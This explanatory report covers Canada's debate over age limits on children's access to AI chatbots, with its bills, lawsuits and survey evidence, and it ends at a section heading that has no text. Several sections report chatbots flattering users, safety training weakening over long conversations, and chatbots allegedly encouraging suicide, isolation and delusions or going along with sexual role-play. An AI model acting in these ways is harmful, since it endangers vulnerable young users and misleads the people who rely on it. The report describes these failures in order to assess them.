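# Canada's debate over age limits on children's access to AI chatbots

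## What did the minister say about chatbots and age?

On 23 October 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, spoke at a conference in Montreal about his approach to regulating AI. In an interview with The Canadian Press, the national news agency, he said that a privacy bill he was preparing could restrict access to AI chatbots by age to protect children. An AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that generates replies in natural language. At the time, no federal law set a minimum age for using one. The government has since introduced two relevant bills, but neither had become law by early December 2026.

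The agency's story ran the next morning, and CFJC Today's *AI minister considering adding age restrictions on chatbot access to privacy bill* (2025) is dated 24 October. Some later accounts put the remarks in January 2026, probably because copies of the story were saved that month and the Global News version, *Age restrictions for AI chatbots may be in new privacy bill*, has no publication date in its text. The error matters because by late January Solomon was talking about a separate online harms bill that another minister would introduce. In October no such plan was public, and he was speaking only of his own privacy bill.

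The minister spoke to an audience that had come to discuss regulation at a two-day event organised by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The centre's notice for the event, *Attention* (2025), invited lawmakers, academics and technologists to consider whether democracies can still govern in the digital age. On the second day, Megan Garcia urged governments outside the United States to legislate. She had sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son.

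### What an age restriction could mean

Solomon said people had been asking the government whether there should be "a certain age-appropriate access to certain parts of chatbots". He committed only to considering the question: "We're going to look at that." In the published interview, he did not name an age or a method of checking users' ages. At least three different rules would fit what he said.

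One possibility is a minimum age, below which people may not hold an account or use the service. This is probably what most readers took from the headline. Such a rule is easy to state but blunt, because it would shut out a fifteen-year-old who wants help with algebra as well as one who spends the night confiding in a simulated boyfriend. It would also affect adults, because a company cannot identify the children among its users without checking everyone in some way.

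Limits on particular features would let children use chatbots but change what the chatbots do for them. Such rules are usually called age-appropriate design. A company might turn off sexual role-play for users under 18, or stop the chatbot from remembering their earlier conversations. The phrase "certain parts of chatbots" fits this reading best, though a chatbot does not divide into parts as neatly as a website does. Developers can switch off a separate function, such as image generation or a menu of characters, for some users. Keeping an ordinary conversation away from a subject is harder, because users type homework questions and personal confessions into the same text box. Developers have to shape the replies through training, standing instructions or filters, which sometimes fail.

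Solomon may also have meant that a child could use a chatbot once a parent consented. Privacy laws usually govern when a company may collect personal information and whose permission it needs, so this reading fits such a law best. The company would have to establish that the user is a child and that the consenting adult is the child's parent. Consent alone would still leave the child using the same chatbot as adults.

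Parliament could combine these, for instance by setting a minimum age for some chatbots and limiting features on the rest. Any combination would require companies to use some form of age assurance, meaning a way to find out a user's age.

Companion chatbots are those that people design or use for an ongoing personal relationship, such as a friendship or romance. Character.AI offers invented characters, so the relationship is part of the product. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, but a lonely teenager can still confide in it. The lawsuits in the news that October concerned both companies' products. A rule limited to products sold as companions would not cover teenagers who use ChatGPT this way, while a rule for all chatbots would also cover a great deal of use for schoolwork.

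The quotations don't show whether the minister meant feature limits or a minimum age, and he may well not have decided. His own wording is closer to feature limits, but the agency's paraphrase, "age restrictions on access", is closer to a minimum age.

### The rest of the interview

Solomon told the agency that he still rejected broad AI regulation but was open to acting on specific issues that were urgent and current. This matched what he had said since taking office. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, he promised to move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. He argued that international attempts to constrain AI had not worked because the United States and China had no desire to join them, and that Canada would waste time by acting alone. He made an exception for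 data protection and privacy, where he planned to focus his regulatory effort. An age rule inside a privacy bill therefore fit his programme, whereas a general AI law would not have.

The minister was wary of regulating on the basis of the cases that had put chatbots on the agenda. He said he had raised one of the suicides with representatives of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but that it was "very hard to jump to conclusions about how to regulate" from one horrific case. This is fair, because a single death can show that a harm is possible but not how common it is or which rule would have prevented it. But his caution is a little at odds with his preference for narrow measures. A government that waits for specific and urgent problems before acting will often learn of them through single terrible cases, and will then have to decide how much more evidence it wants.

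He sounded more certain about deepfakes, which are deceptive images and videos made with AI. He was considering including a right to delete them in the same bill, and said he strongly believed that Canadians wanted action. When Solomon introduced his privacy bill in June 2026, he told reporters that it would give Canadians a right to deletion that extended to deepfakes (CFJC Today, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion*, 2026). He was still citing this right at a press conference in Vancouver on 10 November 2026 (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*, 2026).

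Solomon gave the October interview during a consultation on updating Canada's AI strategy. He had asked a group of experts to help, and about 6,500 Canadians had sent in their views. He said he was open to what both had to say, which is another reason to read his chatbot remark as an idea under review.

### The minister and his office

Solomon was new to politics. He had spent more than two decades in broadcasting, including as host of political programmes on the public broadcaster CBC and the private network CTV, according to his official biography, the Government of Canada's *The Honourable Evan Solomon* (2025). The House of Commons' *Roles* lists his first election, in Toronto Centre, on 28 April 2025 and his appointment as a minister on 13 May. Prime Minister Mark Carney had just created the post. Until then, the industry minister had been largely responsible for AI, according to CFJC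 Today's *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025).

The new minister, Solomon, had no department of his own. On the day he was appointed, the cabinet assigned two existing departments to support him, Industry and Canadian Heritage, which is responsible for culture (Department of Justice Canada, *Order Designating the Department of Industry and the Department of Canadian Heritage*, 2025). Seven weeks later, on 3 July, it repealed that order and left him with only Industry's support (Canada Gazette, *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister*, 2025). Work on the bills was later divided along the same lines, with Solomon handling the privacy bill and the culture minister, Marc Miller, handling the bill on online harms.

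In October, Solomon said his bill "could" include an age restriction. He was speaking about the part of the law he controlled, but he could not decide even that part alone, because the Department of Justice drafts government bills on instructions from cabinet.

### How a federal bill becomes law

A bill has to pass both chambers of Parliament, the elected House of Commons and the appointed Senate, in identical words. The House of Commons' *Legislative Process* sets out the stages. For a government bill that starts in the Commons, they run as follows:

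1. At first reading a minister introduces the bill, normally without debate.
2. At second reading members debate its general scope and principle. They cannot change the text at this point.
3. A committee hears witnesses, then goes through the bill clause by clause. This is where members usually make detailed amendments.
4. At report stage the whole House can consider further amendments. The Speaker, who presides, will not normally select ones that the committee considered or could have considered.
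5. At third reading the House votes on the final form.
6. The Senate takes the bill through a similar process. If senators amend it, the bill goes back to the Commons until the two chambers agree, and in practice the Senate usually gives way.
7. The Governor General, who represents the monarch, gives royal assent, and the bill becomes an Act.

An Act may take effect on the day of royal assent, on a later date named in the Act, or on a date set by order of the Governor in Council, which in practice means cabinet.

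Much of the detail can come later still, in regulations. These are legally binding rules that cabinet, a minister or another body makes under a power in the Act, without a new vote in Parliament. The Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on Regulation* governs how federal departments develop them. Departments normally publish a draft in Part I of the Canada Gazette, the government's official journal, with an analysis of its expected effects. The public then usually has 30 days to comment, or at least 70 for some technical rules that could significantly affect international trade. The final text appears in Part II. Cabinet and ministers must follow the directive, but other bodies with power to make regulations are only strongly encouraged to do so.

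Parliament could write an age limit for chatbots into the Act, or it could give cabinet or a regulator the power to set one later. In the second case, a limit might still follow even if the bill passes without one.

### The bills that died in January 2025

Government bills also lapse, or "die on the order paper" (the House's agenda), if they are unfinished when the government ends a session of Parliament, a step called prorogation. Two bills on related subjects lapsed this way on 6 January 2025.

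Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, proposed a consumer privacy act, an act creating a data protection tribunal, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Bill C-27 summary*. The AI act would have let a minister order an organisation to stop using or offering a "high-impact" AI system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, according to the Library of Parliament. It also provided for heavy penalties. The law firm Gowling WLG counts three attempts to replace the private-sector privacy law: a bill that died when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021, C-27, and Solomon's bill.

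Bill C-63, the Online Harms Act of 2024, would have placed new requirements on social media companies and created an online regulator, according to *Government to bring forward online harms bill, AI minister says* (Karadeglija, 2026). When some people later suggested extending its model to chatbots, the law professor Michael Geist opposed the idea in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026).

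Neither C-27 nor C-63 set a minimum age for chatbots, but their failure helps explain why the subject came up in connection with privacy legislation. Solomon had said in June 2025 that C-27 was "not gone", but that he would have to re-examine it, and he was interested in its privacy half. Carney's government had at first signalled that it would not revive C-63 in the same form and would address parts of online harm in other legislation. In October 2025, the privacy bill was therefore the most obvious place for a federal rule about children and chatbots.

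### Main events to December 2026

- **13 May 2025:** Carney appoints Solomon as Canada's first AI minister.
- **23 October 2025:** Solomon says his privacy bill could restrict access to chatbots by age. The Canadian Press publishes the interview the next day.
- **23 January 2026:** The Canadian Press reports Solomon's statement that Miller will bring forward a separate online harms bill.
- **4 June 2026:** Carney announces a national AI strategy, "AI for All", which Solomon promotes in Montreal the following day, as recorded in the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).
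- **10 June 2026:** The government introduces Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. CP24's *Ottawa moves to ban kids under 16 from social media* (2026) leads on the age limit for social media; the bill also covers chatbots, without a minimum age for them.
- **15 June 2026:** Solomon introduces Bill C-36, the privacy bill.
- **October 2026:** The House debates Bill C-34. By 5 November it is before the heritage committee, which has planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, according to Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*
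- **1 December 2026:** Miller appears before the committee and floats adding video game platforms to the bill, as reported by Collins (2026), in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*.
- **5 December 2026:** One day of public testimony on Bill C-34 remains, and the committee expects to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

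## What does the evidence show about chatbots and harm to children?

The evidence now goes beyond the individual cases that made Solomon cautious in October 2025, but it is uneven. Researchers have good figures on how many children use chatbots, but less evidence on what chatbots tell them. Very little research can show whether chatbots leave children better or worse off, and the most useful experiment so far tested adults.

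Public debate tends to mix several kinds of evidence. Individual cases, most of which became public through lawsuits, show how a chatbot could harm one person. Tests in which researchers pose as teenagers show what a chatbot will tell a child, but not how the answers affect children, because no child takes part. To show that chatbots cause harm, a study has to compare people who are alike except in how they use chatbots, usually by randomly assigning them to groups. Most research on children instead consists of surveys that measure chatbot use and mental health at the same time, so it can't show whether the chatbot use or the distress came first.

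### How many children use chatbots, and for what?

Most of the detailed figures are American. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, published the newest in October 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) breaks these figures down by age. It shows that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds have used a chatbot. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, so the companies' own limits fail to keep out many younger children.

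Other surveys asked more about what young people use chatbots for. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents results from the Pew Research Center. The JED Foundation, an American charity for young people's mental health, asked students about chatbots and their well-being in the same survey (NPR, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, asked about mental health advice (HealthDay, 2026). The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* summarises the best Canadian figures on children, which come from Ontario schools.

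| Survey | Who answered | When | Main findings on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media (Youth AI Safety Institute) | 1,211 US children aged 9 to 17 | Published October 2026 | 65% have used AI in their free time; 47% of teenagers and 26% of younger children use it at least weekly |
| Pew (McClain and colleagues) | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | September–October 2025 | 64% use chatbots; 54% have used them for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
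| JED (NPR) | About 5,500 US students aged 9 to 17 | October 2025–April 2026 | 90% have used a chatbot; nearly two-thirds use one both for schoolwork and for company or coping |
| RAND (HealthDay) | 1,009 US people aged 12 to 21 | November 2025 | 19.2% have sought mental health advice from one |
| Ontario (University of Ottawa) | 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12, in four school boards | May 2025–March 2026 | 21% have sought help with feelings or relationships |

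The figures for emotional use range from 12% to nearly two-thirds, mostly because the surveys asked different questions. Pew asked about emotional support or advice. JED also counted students who used a chatbot as a companion, or when they felt stressed or overwhelmed. A fifteen-year-old in Texas told NPR he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be fine. He might well count in JED's figure but not in Pew's.

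The samples differ too. JED's students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation, whereas Pew's sample represents all American teenagers who live with their parents. Pew's number is the safer guide to the United States, though it is a year old and use is growing. In a similar RAND survey of 1,058 people, run a year before its latest one, only 13.1% had sought mental health advice from AI, according to HealthDay (2025).

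Figures for companion chatbots are less reliable. In an earlier Common Sense Media survey, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and 13% used one every day, as Nightingale reported for The Post Millennial. But only 33% used companions for social interaction and relationships, and 46% thought of them as a tool or program, so the 72% probably includes a lot of ordinary chatbot use. The same number appears in *Gen(Z)AI*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's report on a Canadian youth forum, but it is very likely the American figure, not a measurement of Canadian teenagers. According to the same report, 73% of young Canadian adults used AI for school or work in 2025, up from 59% the year before.

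All these surveys rely on what children remember and are willing to admit. Parents know less. In Pew's survey, about half of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) used records of app use instead of self-reports. It found that up to half of the adolescents had used AI apps and that a small group used them heavily. If any harm falls mainly on that small group, an average across all teenagers could hide it.

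### Encouragement of self-harm

The most serious allegation is that chatbots have encouraged young people to harm themselves. No developer intends this, but the usual way of training a chatbot makes it possible. Developers reward replies that people rate highly, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. This leads to sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, said in The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) that chatbots "tend to affirm whatever the user is saying". This does little damage when a student wants praise for an essay, but it could do serious harm when a teenager writes that nobody would miss them.

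Developers train chatbots to respond to messages about suicide with concern and a crisis line number, but these safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, yet give an answer that breaks its own rules after many more messages, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long exchanges. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so weeks of despairing messages could make its replies more despairing too.

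Kristie Carrier, a New Brunswick mother, alleges this pattern in a lawsuit over her daughter Alice's death by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first told Alice to seek help but later echoed her distrust of helplines and pushed her into isolation. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press.

Tests of chatbots' answers have had mixed results. In an August 2025 study covered by Fortune (2025), researchers asked popular chatbots 30 questions about suicide. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the researchers, said the chatbots mostly turned the problem back on the person by telling them to call a hotline. That is a poor response to someone in distress, but it does not encourage suicide. The researchers acknowledged that they did not test conversations of several turns, where OpenAI says its safeguards are less reliable.

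The same month, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about dangerous subjects, including drug use and eating disorders. ChatGPT often gave warnings but still produced harmful material. The results show that a determined child could get such answers, but they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary child does, because the researchers were looking for failures.

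Both tests, like the conversations in the best-known lawsuits, involved models that OpenAI has since replaced or changed. After one update, OpenAI estimated that its model fell short of the behaviour it wanted 65% to 80% less often in sensitive conversations. It also estimated that the model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI set the standard and ran the tests itself, though outside clinicians graded some of the answers. It also made the test conversations hard on purpose, so the results don't show how often the model fails in everyday use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, announced further changes meant to catch risk that builds up gradually.

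### Garcia v. Character.AI

Megan Garcia's lawsuit, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, was the first of these cases to become widely known. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had been struggling with his mental health before he died by suicide at 14. She sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), Garcia alleged that Character.AI had designed its companion chatbot mainly for sexual role-play while presenting it as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist. Her lawyers also said the company had few, if any, ways to protect her son or alert an adult to how often he talked to the chatbot and what they discussed. This second complaint is about the design of the service and doesn't depend on the chatbot's replies being harmful.

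The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the American constitution's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead.

The case never reached trial. The parties agreed to settle on 7 January 2026 and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April, with no report of anyone reopening the case. Duffy reported for CNN, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, that the defendants also settled four other cases. No court will now decide whether the chatbot caused the death, and the settlement is not evidence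 that it did, because companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's plans to die by suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025).

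OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court answer of 25 November 2025, the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors dating from several years before he first used it, according to Claims Journal (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI promised to make its case respectfully and to begin with the facts.

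The two accounts are partly compatible. A chatbot could tell someone to get help a hundred times and still make matters worse elsewhere in months of conversation. OpenAI itself has described its safeguards weakening, which explains how this could happen. A boy with a long history of suicidal thoughts might also have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. A jury would need to see the full conversations and evidence about the rest of Raine's life to decide between these possibilities.

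That may take some time. By June 2026 a judge had grouped the case with 11 others against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims among the eight cases that the plaintiffs' motion described. Two of the five people who died were minors, Raine and a 17-year-old, and the others were 23, 26 and 48. In August the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial date had been reported by early December.

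The number of lawsuits is still growing. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced new suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI the same week. But more lawsuits don't settle whether chatbots caused the harm. When most teenagers use chatbots, many of those who die by suicide will have used one beforehand, whether or not it played any part, so the details of particular conversations are more informative than the number of cases.

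### Emotional dependence

A chatbot is always available and will stay on one subject for as long as the user likes. It replies in the first person, often warmly, and may remember what a user said last week. People readily attribute feelings to anything that responds this way, and lonely people have more reason to. The worry is that a teenager will come to prefer the chatbot to friends, who are less patient and sometimes disagree, and will get less practice dealing with them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the state attorneys general go further in their suits, treating sycophancy and the imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent.

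The Ontario survey is the best evidence that students who use AI for emotional support are more likely to be distressed. Among students who had used it this way, 57.7% met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other students. Students who had turned to AI for support also felt lonelier and less valued by other people. After the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, the sense of mattering to others and use of AI for schoolwork, the rate of serious emotional problems in this group was 26% higher than among other students, down from almost double.

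It's hard to know which of those two figures is closer to the truth, because the survey measured everything at once and can't show whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. If students turn to chatbots because they are lonely, the adjustment is right and AI doesn't explain most of the raw difference. But if chatbots make students lonelier, the adjustment removes part of the harm the researchers were looking for. Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, said the results do not mean that AI is causing the struggles, and that emotional use may instead be a sign that a young person needs more human support.

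JED's researchers found the same pattern in the United States, where students who used AI while in emotional distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. They too warned that this doesn't show AI use was the cause. Anne Maheux, the psychologist who led the study of recorded app use, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest an effect in both directions, with unhappy children seeking out chatbots that may then make them unhappier. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) is based on a large national survey, which also can't show whether AI use causes depressive symptoms.

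*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing cause. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage faded among heavy users. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

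That last result is the one people quote, but it doesn't establish that talking longer made participants lonelier. They chose how long to talk, and the loneliest may have talked the most. The evidence on voice is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to voice or text. Everyone had a chatbot, though, so the experiment can't show how they would have fared without one. It also lasted only four weeks, and its participants were adults, so fifteen-year-olds may react differently.

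### Delusions

Sycophancy could also reinforce false beliefs. For example, someone might tell a chatbot that strangers are sending them signals, and the chatbot might treat the idea as interesting and help develop it. If the person comes back more convinced, with new "evidence", the chatbot might agree again, whereas a friend or parent would probably object at some point. Leyton-Brown said this kind of reinforcement "can be really dangerous" for people suffering from delusions.

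The state attorneys general allege that ChatGPT has encouraged paranoia and delusions in individual users, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to children. It is also difficult to tell whether a chatbot started a delusion or the user was already developing it. A chatbot could plausibly encourage delusions, especially in someone who uses it for hours a day, but the evidence that this happens to children is weaker than the evidence on self-harm or dependence.

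### Sexual content

Companion chatbots play characters in stories that users steer. If a user makes a romantic scene sexual, a model trained to stay in character and please the user will tend to go along unless a safeguard stops it. SickKids, the children's hospital in Toronto, warns in a brief on chatbots that users can bypass content filters, so children may come across material unsuitable for their age.

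Garcia's complaint is the best-known allegation of this kind. The risk is probably lower on a general-purpose assistant that a child uses for homework. None of the surveys above reports how many children have had sexual conversations with a chatbot, and children might not answer honestly if asked. Researchers can pose as children to find out whether a service allows such conversations, and a regulator could repeat the test after each update. The effects on children are much harder to study, because no ethics board would let researchers assign children to have these conversations.

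### Bad health advice

A chatbot can give a confident answer about a symptom or a medicine without examining anyone or knowing their medical history. It relies on the user to mention the relevant details, and a twelve-year-old may not know which details are relevant. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users adds to the problem if the child has already decided on something harmful, such as an extreme diet, and only wants approval.

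Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy claim ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. This is the most serious allegation so far, but it does not clearly involve a child. The state attorneys general also complain of dangerous medical advice.

Young people seem mostly content with the advice they get from chatbots. In RAND's latest survey, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot about their mental health found the answer helpful, and 42.8% asked at least monthly, according to AJMC (2026). The researchers cautioned that the ratings may reflect flattery more than good guidance. Any study that relies on users' opinions has this problem, because users will rate a sycophantic chatbot highly whether or not it is right.

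### Evidence of benefit

Schoolwork is among the most common uses of chatbots, and teenagers think chatbots help with it. In Pew's survey, about a quarter of all teenagers said chatbots had been extremely or very helpful for completing schoolwork, another 25% said somewhat helpful, and 3% said they were of little or no help. Some students told NPR they used chatbots in ways a teacher would welcome, such as generating practice questions before a test.

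In a Pew survey, one teenager in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 59% thought students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often. These answers can't show how chatbots affect learning, because students can complete schoolwork without learning from it. A proper test would compare similar students who worked with and without a chatbot, then examine both groups without one.

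Accessibility is a plausible benefit with less evidence. A chatbot can rewrite a page in simpler words for a child with a reading disability, or explain an assignment in the language a newcomer speaks at home. The child can ask as many times as needed, with no one else watching. None of the surveys above shows how many children depend on chatbots in this way, so the benefit is easy to overlook in a discussion about harm.

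The hardest benefit to weigh is help for young people who may have no one else to ask. In Ontario, emotional use of AI was higher among racialized and gender-diverse students, some of whom may have reasons not to confide in the adults around them. Jonathan Cantor, one of the RAND researchers, said many young people appear to use chatbots for mental health advice without parents or clinicians knowing.

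Whether chatbots help these young people is uncertain. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes another survey, in which about half of the young people who used AI for mental health support felt neutral or negative about it. Those who used it in place of professional care were especially likely to be dissatisfied, which counts against the argument that young people without other care need chatbots. RAND's figure of 91.7% is much more favorable, but the surveys asked different questions, and someone can find one piece of advice helpful while being disappointed with the support as a whole.

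### Does the risk fall at a particular age?

None of this evidence identifies an age at which the risk falls. The Ontario survey comes closest, because it covered children from about 9 to 18. According to Medical Dialogues, the researchers found that the link between emotional use of AI and emotional problems did not differ significantly by school level. With almost 40,000 students, they would probably have detected a large difference. But emotional use of AI may not cause the problems, so the result is weak evidence on whether a chatbot is more dangerous for a ten-year-old than for a seventeen-year-old.

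Data on chatbot use don't show an age threshold either. Use rises steadily from age nine, and seeking mental health advice from chatbots becomes more common towards adulthood. In RAND's earlier survey, 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21 had sought such advice, compared with 13.1% of the whole sample. The people in the lawsuits range in age from 14 to 48, although lawsuits aren't a reliable basis for estimating risk.

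There are still good reasons to expect younger children to be more vulnerable. *Adolescent Health and Generative AI* (Nagata, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes adolescence as a sensitive period of development and points to earlier findings on screen time and social media. Some doctors want Parliament to act without waiting for more research. One of them, a pediatrician, urged MPs in November 2026 to pass the government's digital safety bill quickly (The Canadian Press, *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking*, 2026). But children mature gradually and at different speeds, so legislators would need more than a general expectation of greater vulnerability to justify setting an age limit for chatbots at 16 rather than 14 or 18.

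## What happened to the idea between October 2025 and June 2026?

An age limit for chatbots started as a possible clause in Evan Solomon's privacy bill. By the spring of 2026, the decision had passed to the culture minister, Marc Miller, who was preparing a separate bill on online harms. Miller decided against a limit, and the bill he introduced on 10 June covers chatbots but sets no minimum age for them. Solomon's bill, introduced five days later, does not appear to set one either.

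### A second bill

On 23 January 2026 Solomon said the government was working on online harms legislation, which Miller would bring forward. Karadeglija reported that this bill would be separate from Solomon's privacy bill and from a 2025 justice bill that would criminalize some deepfakes. Advocates for women and children had been asking the government to revive the failed Online Harms Act. The Globe and Mail had reported that the new bill might ban children under 14 from social media, so an age limit was already under discussion, though not for chatbots.

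The chatbot idea moved to Miller's bill, apparently without an announcement. The move made sense because a privacy law controls what a company does with personal information, while the worst allegations about chatbots concern what they tell children. Limits on sexual role-play, or on how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, fit more easily in an online safety law.

Two events early in the year also gave the government stronger reasons to regulate chatbots. Neither was mainly about children using them.

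### Grok and the sexualised images

In January, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to digitally undress women and children in pictures. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* puts the number of non-consensual sexualised images in the millions. That is a campaigning document, so the figure is best treated as rough, but even a small fraction of it would be a serious failure.

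A minimum age for users would have done little to prevent this. Someone could alter a girl's photograph even if she had never used Grok, and adults could make such images as easily as teenagers could. The scandal was a better argument for making companies block these images and helping victims get them removed.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The company banned the account but did not contact the police. The shooter got around the ban with a second account, The Canadian Press reported in Narcity's *Manitoba premier says social media ban coming for kids, like Australia*. Solomon summoned OpenAI officials over the case, according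 to a photo caption in The Wire Report's *Liberals to introduce law guaranteeing ‘right to privacy’ on Monday* (2026).

The case soon became part of the argument about age limits, and a reporter raised it when asking Miller why his bill had none for chatbots. But the shooter was 18, so a minimum age of 16, which Miller chose for social media, would not have applied at the time of the attack or when OpenAI flagged the conversations in June 2025, eight months earlier. A minimum age of 18 could have applied in June 2025 only if the shooter was still 17.

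The more relevant question is when a company should have to tell the police about a user who seems dangerous. OpenAI had found something worrying enough to close the account, and it decided alone to do nothing more. No Canadian regulator had the power to review that decision.

Privacy law doesn't seem to have been an absolute barrier to reporting. The federal act already lets companies give personal information to government institutions on their own initiative, without the person's consent, in limited circumstances, though these provisions don't require it. Solomon's bill would keep them, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights. Without seeing the conversations of June 2025, it's hard to say whether they met the conditions.

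A duty to report with a low threshold would send many private conversations to the police, because people also write violent things to chatbots when they are angry or working on a crime novel. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warned against starting with reporting for this reason, and because it would neglect companies' earlier design decisions. Miller's bill addresses part of the problem by requiring chatbot companies to have a crisis protocol for users who express a wish to commit violence or harm themselves.

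The second account is somewhat relevant to age limits. If a company can't keep out someone it has already identified and banned, it may also struggle to keep out a fourteen-year-old who enters a false date of birth.

After the shooting, the centre urged Solomon and Miller to stop treating online harms and the safety of AI products as separate issues. It wanted them to reintroduce parts of the old Online Harms Act and extend them to publicly available chatbots. Companies would have to assess the risks of their chatbots, publish plans to reduce those risks and meet standards for age-appropriate design. An independent regulator would enforce these requirements. The published summary of the proposal does not mention keeping children off chatbots.

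### What was Miller considering in April?

In April, members of the governing Liberal Party passed a non-binding resolution on children and social media. Narcity described it as backing the same idea as Australia's law, which sets a minimum age for social media accounts. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the idea merited consideration. By Narcity's description, the resolution did not address chatbots.

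Miller spoke to reporters in Ottawa on 15 April, and accounts of his position differ. Bloomberg Law's *Canada Mulls Age Restrictions on AI Chatbots and Social Media* (2026) reported that the government was "seriously" considering a ban or moratorium on young people using either chatbots or social media. The Canadian Press reported that he was "very seriously" considering a ban for social media, but would wait for an expert panel on online harms to say whether the bill should cover chatbots at all.

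The Canadian Press version is probably more precise. Bloomberg Law quotes only one full sentence from Miller on a ban, and it is about social media. In it, he said a ban could be an important element but not the only one. It would also be odd to seriously consider a chatbot ban while still asking experts whether chatbots belonged in the bill. But a minister can explore two options at once, and Miller may have spoken less carefully than the bill's drafters later had to write.

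At least some of the government's advisers wanted the bill to cover chatbots, according to a Canadian Press headline that Narcity carried. This is weak evidence of what the panel thought about a minimum age, because an adviser could want the bill to cover chatbots and still oppose one.

On 25 April 2026, Manitoba's premier, Wab Kinew, promised to ban children in the province from both social media and chatbots.

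### Why did Miller leave chatbots out of the age limit?

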